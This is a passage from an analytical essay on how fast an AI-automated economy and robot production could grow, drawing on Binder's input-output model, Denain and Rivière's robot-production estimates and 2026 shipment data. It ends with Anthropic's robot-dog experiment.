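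Davidson and Hadshar trust an estimate based on factory output more than the one based on payback. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (Davidson and Hadshar write billions, evidently by mistake). If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect AI management to cut this to a year or less. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this estimate, so Binder's own figure of about a year does not independently confirm theirs.

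### The fastest growth a machine economy could sustain

Manufacturers can't reproduce themselves alone, because they need ore, electricity, roads and buildings from other industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder traces these needs through the whole economy with input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the technique in the 1930s. Binder writes that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That was much easier than predicting a robot economy, because the economy of 1950 still had human workers and mostly the same industries as in 1945.

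The tables cover 398 American industries in 2017. Other statistics give the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder replaces all the workers with two new industries, one making robots and one selling computing power. He then looks for the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together if the economy reinvested everything it made. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It has to satisfy

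x = Ax + gBx

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. A is a table of the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment, so Ax is everything the economy uses up in production. B is a table of the buildings and equipment each industry needs per dollar of annual output, so Bx is the economy's total capital. The growth rate is g, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at that rate. In words, all output either replaces what production uses up or adds to capital.

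Rearranging the equation gives

(I − A)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The term (I − A)⁻¹ turns a list of goods that somebody wants into the total output needed to deliver them, counting suppliers, suppliers' suppliers and so on. The left-hand side is the output needed to build all the economy's capital from scratch. For most mixes of industries, this output has different proportions from x. For example, the economy may make too many office services and too few machine tools to rebuild its capital in the right proportions. For one mix, called an eigenvector, the proportions match and the two lists differ only by a scale factor, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B is the number of years the economy would need to reproduce all its capital at its current level of output. The growth rate g is one divided by that number, and the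 doubling time is ln 2 / g, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each $1 of machines produces $0.90 of new machines a year and loses $0.10 to wear. The surplus is $0.80, so the annual growth rate, g, is 0.8 and output doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.8 years, or about 10 months. If the owners reinvest half the surplus and consume the rest, g is 0.4 and output doubles in about 21 months.

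An example with two industries shows how one can slow the growth of the other. Suppose that producing $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of machinery and uses $0.20 of electricity, while generating $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of machinery. If generating electricity took no machinery, the growth rate g would be 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the economy would double in about four months. Counting the machinery in power stations, each $1 of yearly machine output requires $0.50 + $0.20 × 4 = $1.30 of machinery, so g falls to 0.77 and doubling takes about 11 months. Power stations have over 60% of the machinery in this economy, although their output is worth only a fifth as much as the machine makers' output.

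### What slows the machine economy down

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds obstacles one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, calculated from I − A and B, for three ways of running the plants. Each row includes the obstacles in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
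|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing power | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Results are similar for other rich countries. If labour were free, Germany would double in 21 months, France in 12, and the average country in about 15, though these estimates use coarser data.

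The cost of robots and computers has little effect on the doubling time at Binder's central prices. He assumes that one robot does the work of about four full-time employees, because it can work around the clock, and that one server does the mental work of about 130. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's plant hours rises from 15 months to 25. Elsewhere, Binder calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant, which understates it. The true cost of computing may also be more than ten times his figure, which relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were 100 times the central estimate, the hardware would cost over $300,000 for each worker it replaced, and at a wage of $70,000 it would take nearly five years to pay for itself.

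Construction delays slow growth more when an economy is growing faster. In the one-industry example, suppose that new machines enter service a year after the economy makes them. Today's output then has to supply the machines for next year's larger economy, so the growth rate g satisfies g × e^g = 0.8. This gives a g of about 0.49, and output doubles in 17 months instead of 10. In the full model, the longest delays Binder tries, two years for buildings and six months for equipment, lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18. The relevant delay is only about half the construction time, since builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder hopes robot crews could routinely finish in three to six months, but this is a guess.

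Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly at first, lowering the growth rate by about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings of the economy. The copper ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Binder estimates that an economy twice today's size would need 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne of copper, and one ten times the size would need 3.3 times as much. Iron, which a machine economy uses most, would need only 1.4 times as much in the tenfold economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. The worst case is dysprosium, a rare metal that helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat, which would need about seven times as much capital in the tenfold economy.

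People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second economy as large as today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Reaching five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

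The machine economy would therefore have to run on electricity within a few doublings. With plants running day and night, the doubling time would be about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 on solar panels with batteries, at the costs expected for 2030. At 2023 costs, the solar economy would take 22 months. Binder acknowledges that a real grid would also need transmission, storage and backup that he leaves out, and the solar figure looks optimistic because four hours of batteries would not keep a steelworks running through a winter night. Energy limits growth the most. Binder finds that in a solar-powered economy, power generation would take about 19 months to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting everything its suppliers use, compared with about a month for machine tools and under three weeks for steel. Even if energy were free, machine tools and steel would still limit growth.

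In these calculations, scarce resources slow growth but don't stop it, provided machines can do all the work. This bears on the claim that resources put a hard limit on what machines could do, however intelligent. If all mining and drilling needed five times as much capital, the fully automated economy would still double in about 17 months. If they needed 20 times as much, it would take just over four years, compared with 23 years for an ordinary economy growing at 3%. Growth at these rates would still reach the limits of the planet fairly soon. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be approaching copper ores so poor that Binder no longer trusts his own extrapolation. Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would supply roughly 330 times today's energy use, a level that energy use would reach after little more than eight doublings.

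### Getting there from today's economy

No country has the mix of industries that would let it grow fastest. In the United States, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to about 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the change would take.

He begins with a simplified case in which investors set up a robot economy beside the ordinary one. Its capital, K, grows because it reinvests everything it makes, and because investors keep adding a share, s, of the ordinary economy's yearly output, Y:

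K′ = gK + sY, which gives K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

K′ is how fast the capital grows, and t is the number of years since the start. If investors put in 13% of US output, about the share that now goes into buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years because each halving sets the robot economy back by roughly one doubling time. An industrial explosion therefore wouldn't need a national effort, and one very rich company might be able to start it.

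The fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at today's level. In it, machinery and metals double within months. Utilities, chiefly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors. At today's plant hours, they double after 4.3 years, quadruple after 6.2 and reach eight times their present size after 7.7. Running all plants day and night would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but Binder expects construction delays and ordinary saving habits to lengthen it to four or five years. With plants running day and night, there would be about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Converting houses and shops into factories would save a few months at most.

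For several years, the beginning of an industrial explosion could look like an investment boom. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise as investors compete for machines and building crews, and thinks factory employment might also rise for a while. Mass unemployment and sudden abundance would therefore be poor warning signs for governments.

### Faster methods

All these figures are based on the methods American industry used in 2017, when labour was expensive and managers bought machines to save it. Binder considers those methods a poor fit for an economy in which labour costs almost nothing. He also calculated what would happen if factories adapted, using only technology that has worked at scale. Mines and mills without people wouldn't need offices, drivers' cabs or payroll departments. They could also install cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, because in an economy that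 doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible share of all equipment for most of its life.

Some old production methods would return, because they use less machinery and robots could do the extra work. A 1947 steel mill, for example, might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it uses less machinery per ton of steel. By this measure, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Binder's central estimate with adapted methods is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, at which output would double in four to eight months if none of it were consumed. This estimate is less certain than the original one, because many goods have changed so much since 1947 that comparing the old and new ways of making them means little.

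Binder also sketches a solar grid that uses better technology, lasts one year instead of 25 and contains as little material as possible. It could generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Even after he adds the factories that build the grid and the time goods spend in transit, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure of days or weeks. But the design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes in large quantities, and robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels. At most, the sketch removes one reason for thinking that such speeds are impossible.

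### What the calculations take for granted

Binder's calculation depends mostly on the premise of full automation. He acknowledges this and argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He allows that they may be right, but calls their prediction "a claim about technology rather than economics". A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had revealed very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since we can't tell from a table of steel purchases whether a robot will be able to rewire a substation.

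Machines might take over physical work much later than office work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with movements that people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates the possible delay with an example economy in which computing power grows by about 22% a year and production needs one cognitive task and one physical task. Machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. This gap of about 80 years comes from the numbers chosen for the example, which imply that the physical task takes ten million times as much computing power. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would be about 23 years. The example shows that cognitive automation need not bring physical automation with it, but it doesn't predict when either will happen.

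Some economists who assume full automation still get slower growth than Binder. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years and growth rises from about 2% a year to 18%, enough to double output in a little over four years. Part of the difference probably comes from what each model counts. Standard growth models lump houses, shops and machine tools together as "capital", although a house can't make another house. Binder instead looks for the mix of industries that reproduces itself fastest. He also measures physical output, whereas the 18% refers to GDP, which depends on prices that would change enormously.

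Binder's calculations also assume that engineers have already developed $30,000 robots that can do any manual job, and AI that can control them on affordable computers. The calculations leave out the years and money needed to develop this technology. Some robots already cost less, such as Unitree's child-sized G1, which Binder mentions at around $13,500, but a low price is of little help if the robot can't do a machinist's job. An industry average can also obscure a shortage of one vital product, and people dispute whether advanced chips would be that product. Holding technology fixed probably makes the estimates too low in the long run, and Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings.

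Binder also assumes that nobody stops the process, and argues that nobody could for long. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state, and if the United States banned them while China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. A country that reinvested less than its rivals would also fall behind. Suppose two countries start level with a growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

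This is a good argument against the idea that a ban would last forever, but a weaker one against the idea that a ban could cause a delay. During the slow early years, the machine economy would consist of large construction sites and power lines that any government could see and refuse to license. Even a delay of a few years would matter to people using the time to make AI systems safer. How fast companies would adopt the machines if governments allowed them is a separate dispute.

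### If a few tasks still need people

Binder calculates that if machines could do all but one in 20 of the tasks in production, 20-fold growth would still be possible. The limit on growth is one divided by the share of work that people still have to do, so leaving them one task in five would allow only fivefold growth, and leaving them one in 100 would allow a hundredfold. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, and Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

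The reply works best if almost anybody can do the remaining tasks, because the ceiling on production depends on the supply of suitable workers as well as on the number of tasks. A laid-off accountant can start carrying parcels up stairs within days, but may need years of training to calibrate chipmaking equipment. If the remaining tasks require that kind of training, the few people who already have the skill will limit production long before it has grown 20-fold.

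Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the objection into a model of economic growth. They treat tasks as "weak links", so that abundance in one task can't make up for scarcity in another:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, Σ means the sum over all tasks, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is ½, the formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). With two tasks that each produce 10 units, Y is 5. If a machine raises the first task's output to a million units while the second stays at 10, Y rises only to just under 10.

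Jones and Tonetti fit this model to American data since 1950. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their projections, the economy is growing at only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These results are preliminary, and they rely on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic" step, which was to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year.

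Despite their different numbers, both sides expect explosive growth once machines can do everything, and both accept that the tasks left to humans would limit growth until then. They disagree about how fast the list of human tasks will shrink. Jones and Tonetti base their slower projection on decades in which engineers automated one task at a time, with a different machine for each. Binder assumes a single kind of AI that can learn nearly any job. The historical pace will be a poor guide if general-purpose robots arrive and learn new tasks easily, but a much better one if each trade needs its own machines and years of adjustment.

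AI could still be dangerous during a slow industrial expansion. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten some of its dangers. Growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are removed, whereas an attacker only has to break one. Someone with an AI that was superhuman at programming could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while people were still doing most of the world's physical work.

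## Production records and the limits of supply

Binder's growth calculations start from an economy in which machines can already do every job. Factories would still have to make those machines, and production records give some idea of how long that would take. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world could make three years after robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that demand for robots would be almost unlimited and that manufacturers would have all the money they could use.

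Denain and Rivière use two methods to estimate how fast robot production could grow. They look at how much faster other industries grew when demand suddenly jumped, and they count the factories, workers and parts that robots would need. In both estimates, they assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion. They also leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

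### How many robots the world makes

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoids kept doubling every six months, there would be about 75 million of them by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many an employer would buy to get work done.

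The quadruped trend is more reliable, because customers already use these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have also undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the simplest models now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are the oldest product and their production is growing the most slowly, but growth in a mature market can speed up again. Arm production had been flat for years before China's industrial expansion set off new growth in the 2010s.

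### What sudden demand did to other industries

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war abruptly raised demand for a complicated product. The table shows the factor by which production grew each year before and after the jump in demand. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
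| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

American fighter production, for example, went from doubling about every three years to doubling about every eight months. From the cases they consider most comparable, Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out the highest and lowest figures in the table. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with enormous government funding. Ukrainian drone makers started in small workshops, yet their production grew to over 2 million drones a year.

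Denain and Rivière apply the range to humanoids by imagining that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. A speed-up of 1.4 would raise that growth to 3.5-fold a year, and a speed-up of 2.2 would raise it to 5.5-fold. By the end of 2030, output would have multiplied by about 44 in the slower case and 170 in the faster one, to between 9 and 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

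This result depends more on the assumed starting pace than on the wartime cases. If humanoid production were growing only as fast as drone production when demand jumped, the same speed-ups would give roughly 1 to 5 million. So the estimate still relies on the humanoid trend that Denain and Rivière consider unreliable, although they slow it down first.

It is also unclear whether wartime production overstates how fast robot production could grow. Governments at war could order car companies to make tanks, and no robot company has that power. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table, so investors would have a stronger reason to remove obstacles to production.

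### Factories and workers

A manufacturer that wants to make far more robots has to wait for new factories. Putting up the building is simpler than installing and testing precision equipment and training people to use it. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

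Western companies can save time by converting car plants. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla has since replaced cars with humanoid robots at its plant in Fremont, California. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*, a Russian-language report from October 2026, says that Tesla stripped out the old car lines in 46 days. Tesla has installed most of a new line that could make a million Optimus robots a year, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Engineers still have about 10,000 components and production details to sort out. Producing a new product in large numbers therefore takes longer than converting the plant.

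Workers look like a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and hopes to reach 10,000. They assume it reaches 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to what car factories achieve. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

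The staffing estimate is probably too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect big plants to use labour more efficiently, but they would have to be more than six times as efficient for the estimate to hold. Still, most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, and companies could train people while building the factories. Even 800,000 workers would be manageable for an industry with unlimited money.

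### Why gearboxes limit humanoids

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Denain and Rivière find the scarce parts by dividing the world's annual output of each part by the number in one robot. A year's output of torque sensors, which measure twisting force, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and a year's output of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million.

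Precision reducers would run out sooner. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, forceful movement a joint needs. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, of three main types.

| Type of reducer | Where a humanoid uses it | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 humanoids |
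| Cycloidal | Often elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Strain wave | Wrists, fingers and other tight spaces | about 12 million | 12 | 1 million humanoids |

A humanoid of this design needs all three, so the world could make at most about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. The practical limit is lower because manufacturers of factory arms and other machines would keep buying reducers too.

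More dexterous hands would lower the limit further. Denain and Rivière's example is a fairly cheap robot without very dexterous hands. They estimate that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that if other companies copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's output would supply only about 200,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers might also lack the equipment to make reducers small enough for fingers. Tesla's management still considers the hand the hardest part to get right, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and developers have sometimes made simple grippers do precise work by improving the software.

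Reducer makers can expand much faster than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times coarser than in chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Existing plans should at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If demand jumped, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Unlike the ceiling of 500,000, which comes from a count of parts, this estimate is a judgement based partly on how aggressively Chinese manufacturers expanded in solar panels and batteries.

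### Two answers for the end of 2030

Taking factories and reducers into account, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These figures barely overlap with the range of 10–30 million estimated from past cases. The estimate based on parts is lower mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

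The lower range deserves more weight because it comes with an explanation of what would cause the delay. But both estimates assume that useful robots already exist. IDC (2026), a market research firm that doesn't make this assumption, forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 10 to 20 times higher.

Drone production would be much easier to expand. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make 100–200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting any hard limit, and that 300–500 million is physically plausible. Drones can carry weapons but are of little use for replacing a transformer or running a mine, so machines that can hurt people could become widespread well before machines that can take over people's physical work.

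Even so, the humanoid figures are large enough to matter for AI's dependence on human workers. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people. Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them. One year's production at the top of the plausible range could match that workforce, but only if the robots had the necessary skills and somebody put them in the right places. Manufacturing limits would then delay self-sufficient AI for several years after capable robots appeared, rather than several decades.

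### What manufacturers made in 2026

Production has continued to grow quickly since Denain and Rivière published their study in April, but nobody knows exactly how quickly. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that about 19,100 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a similar figure and two higher ones: over 22,000 worldwide, according to Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to a Chinese industry alliance. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry group announced more than 40,000 shipments from China.

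The estimates for 2025 were closer together, ranging from about 13,000, in People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), to about 18,000, which CGTN (2026) attributes to IDC. Estimates differ partly because robots can be counted when they are built, shipped or sold. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, according to the company filings that 廖 cites. Differences of that size can't explain a twofold disagreement, however. The industry group has not disclosed how it counts, and its figure is the weakest of the four.

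Counterpoint Research's series is the most useful because its count for 2025, 16,000, matches Denain and Rivière's. In *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), it forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. Its newest figures, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), are over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months, so the forecast looks about right. Going from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year means doubling roughly every seven months, so growth has slowed a little, as Denain and Rivière assumed it would.

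Companies' own targets are much less reliable. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the company had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Tesla has not published output figures for Optimus and expects to deliver the first ones to outside customers around the end of 2027.

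Parts and factories probably don't limit humanoid production now. Fifty thousand robots a year is only a tenth of what the world's reducer makers could supply. UBTECH, another Chinese manufacturer, could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025 but sold only 1,079 full-size ones that year. Customers still buy most humanoids for purposes other than production. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, data collection and research made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports another firm's estimate that industrial and commercial uses exceed 70%, a figure that probably includes robots that greet customers or perform at events. It also says that few robots yet do work of real economic value.

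Sales of older types of robot show how demand grows when customers have a practical use for the machine. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026). At that rate, sales would double about every three years, which is fast for most industries but far slower than the growth in humanoid robots.

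### Supplies that don't cross borders

Denain and Rivière calculate their ceilings as if any factory could buy parts from anywhere, which politics already prevents. Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids, and in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts on security grounds, as An ninh Thủ đô reports. Tesla has also had to deal with Chinese limits on rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors. A country cut off from Chinese suppliers would have a much lower ceiling than the world as a whole, and would have to raise it by building factories, which takes two years or more.

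A part can also be abundant worldwide but scarce for the company that needs it. Denain and Rivière list batteries among the parts that would not hold production back, but Tesla told shareholders in October that battery supply still limited how fast it could make more vehicles, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Cars use far larger batteries than robots do, so this doesn't mean Optimus will run short.

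### Whether chips are the real bottleneck

Robots also need AI systems to control them, and those systems need chips. When Binder published the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that production of the most advanced chips would be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a machine economy needs, even if computing turns out to be expensive, and that the economy could make up for long construction times by building more chip factories than it currently needs.

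Suppose chip factories made up 2% of all capital and took three years to build, while the economy doubled every year. In three years the economy would be eight times as large, so builders would have to start now on enough chip factories for an economy of that size. The additional factories would cost 14% of today's capital. This heavy expense would slow growth but not stop it.

This reply assumes that builders foresee the demand. If nobody did, no amount of money could finish a three-year project in one year. The reader doubted that spending could rapidly expand such a complex industry, and thought the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder remained sceptical but had not studied chips in detail, and conceded that the industry averages in the model might hide a shortage. The small share also depends on an uncertain estimate of the computing power needed to replace a worker.

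Makers of the most advanced chips need lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Older chips don't require these machines, and manufacturers could increase their output more easily. Older chips are good enough for most of the sensors and motor controls in a robot, but the large models that plan its work normally run on advanced ones. A robot economy might therefore have plenty of working bodies and too little computing power to direct them, unless developers found ways to run capable models on simpler hardware.

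Some companies are not waiting for existing suppliers. According to Tesla Mag, SpaceX and Tesla are building a chip factory in Texas, called Terafab, that will make chips for Optimus and other products. Tesla has told shareholders that it plans to begin commissioning equipment at its Austin chip factory in 2027. Commissioning comes before production, and the earlier trouble at Fremont suggests that reaching full output takes much longer.

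### The memory shortage and the data centre votes

In 2026 the chip industry went through a milder version of the shortage that Binder's readers had in mind. AI data centres need many memory chips, and IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

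So far, AI companies have met much of their demand by outbidding other customers, such as phone makers, for chips that factories could already produce. This supports the view that a rich industry can get what it needs from a limited supply. But outbidding works only while other customers are still buying chips that AI companies could take. If AI orders take half of all memory, AI companies could double their share once, and would then have all of it. Further growth would have to come from new factories or more efficient use of memory.

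Data centres also need land and electricity. In Binder's model, electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand. Tesla told shareholders that grid limits were driving demand for its large batteries, which help data centres meet the rules for connecting to the grid. Tesla has a reason to stress the problem because it sells the batteries, but they can ease part of it by letting data centres draw less power from the grid at peak times.

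Voters have also limited data centre construction. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict it. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

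These votes are good evidence that people will resist the visible side of AI growth even when they aren't thinking about loss of control, but much weaker evidence that resistance can stop that growth. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, or abroad, as Binder expects robot makers to do. Local refusals would slow the whole industry only if they spread faster than companies could find sites with enough power.

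### Which limits would give way

None of these limits is permanent at the scale Denain and Rivière consider. Money has the fastest effect on existing capacity, where it can redirect memory chips within months and convert a car plant to making robots within a year. It can also pay for 20 factories at once instead of one, but it does much less to shorten the time each factory takes. A very rich robot industry would therefore make many more robots after the initial delay, but wouldn't shorten that delay by much. The closest to fixed limits here are the six to nine months needed for a factory in China and the further year or so needed to bring a new product up to full production. Chip factories and power stations take longer, at least until there are enough robots to help build them.

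Political limits work differently. A company can't simply buy a licence that a government refuses to grant, but a government can lift an import ban overnight if it decides its rivals are getting ahead.

The delay in expanding production protects people only if it starts after capable robots arrive. Denain and Rivière measure it from the moment demand jumps, and assume that manufacturers then spend most of a year on construction. But Tesla has already installed most of a line for making a million robots a year, before delivering any Optimus robots to outside customers. If other companies also build ahead of demand, much of the construction will be finished by the time a better AI model makes the robots worth buying.

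## Experiments with AI-controlled robots and self-building machines

Building robot factories early is worthwhile only if some AI model can make the robots useful. General AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can now get unfamiliar robots working very quickly, but they are still poor at moving them precisely. Models trained specially for robots move them much better but fail more often when the task is new.

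### A chatbot and a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to spend a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, could use Claude, while the other four could use only the internet and each other's help. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

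Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading its sensors, which was surprisingly hard. The team without Claude believed a false claim it found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and succeeded only after the organisers gave it a hint. That team then wrote its steering program faster than the other team did. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball on its own. The experiment had only two teams, and the four people without Claude normally used it every day, so losing it may have slowed them down more than it would slow most people.

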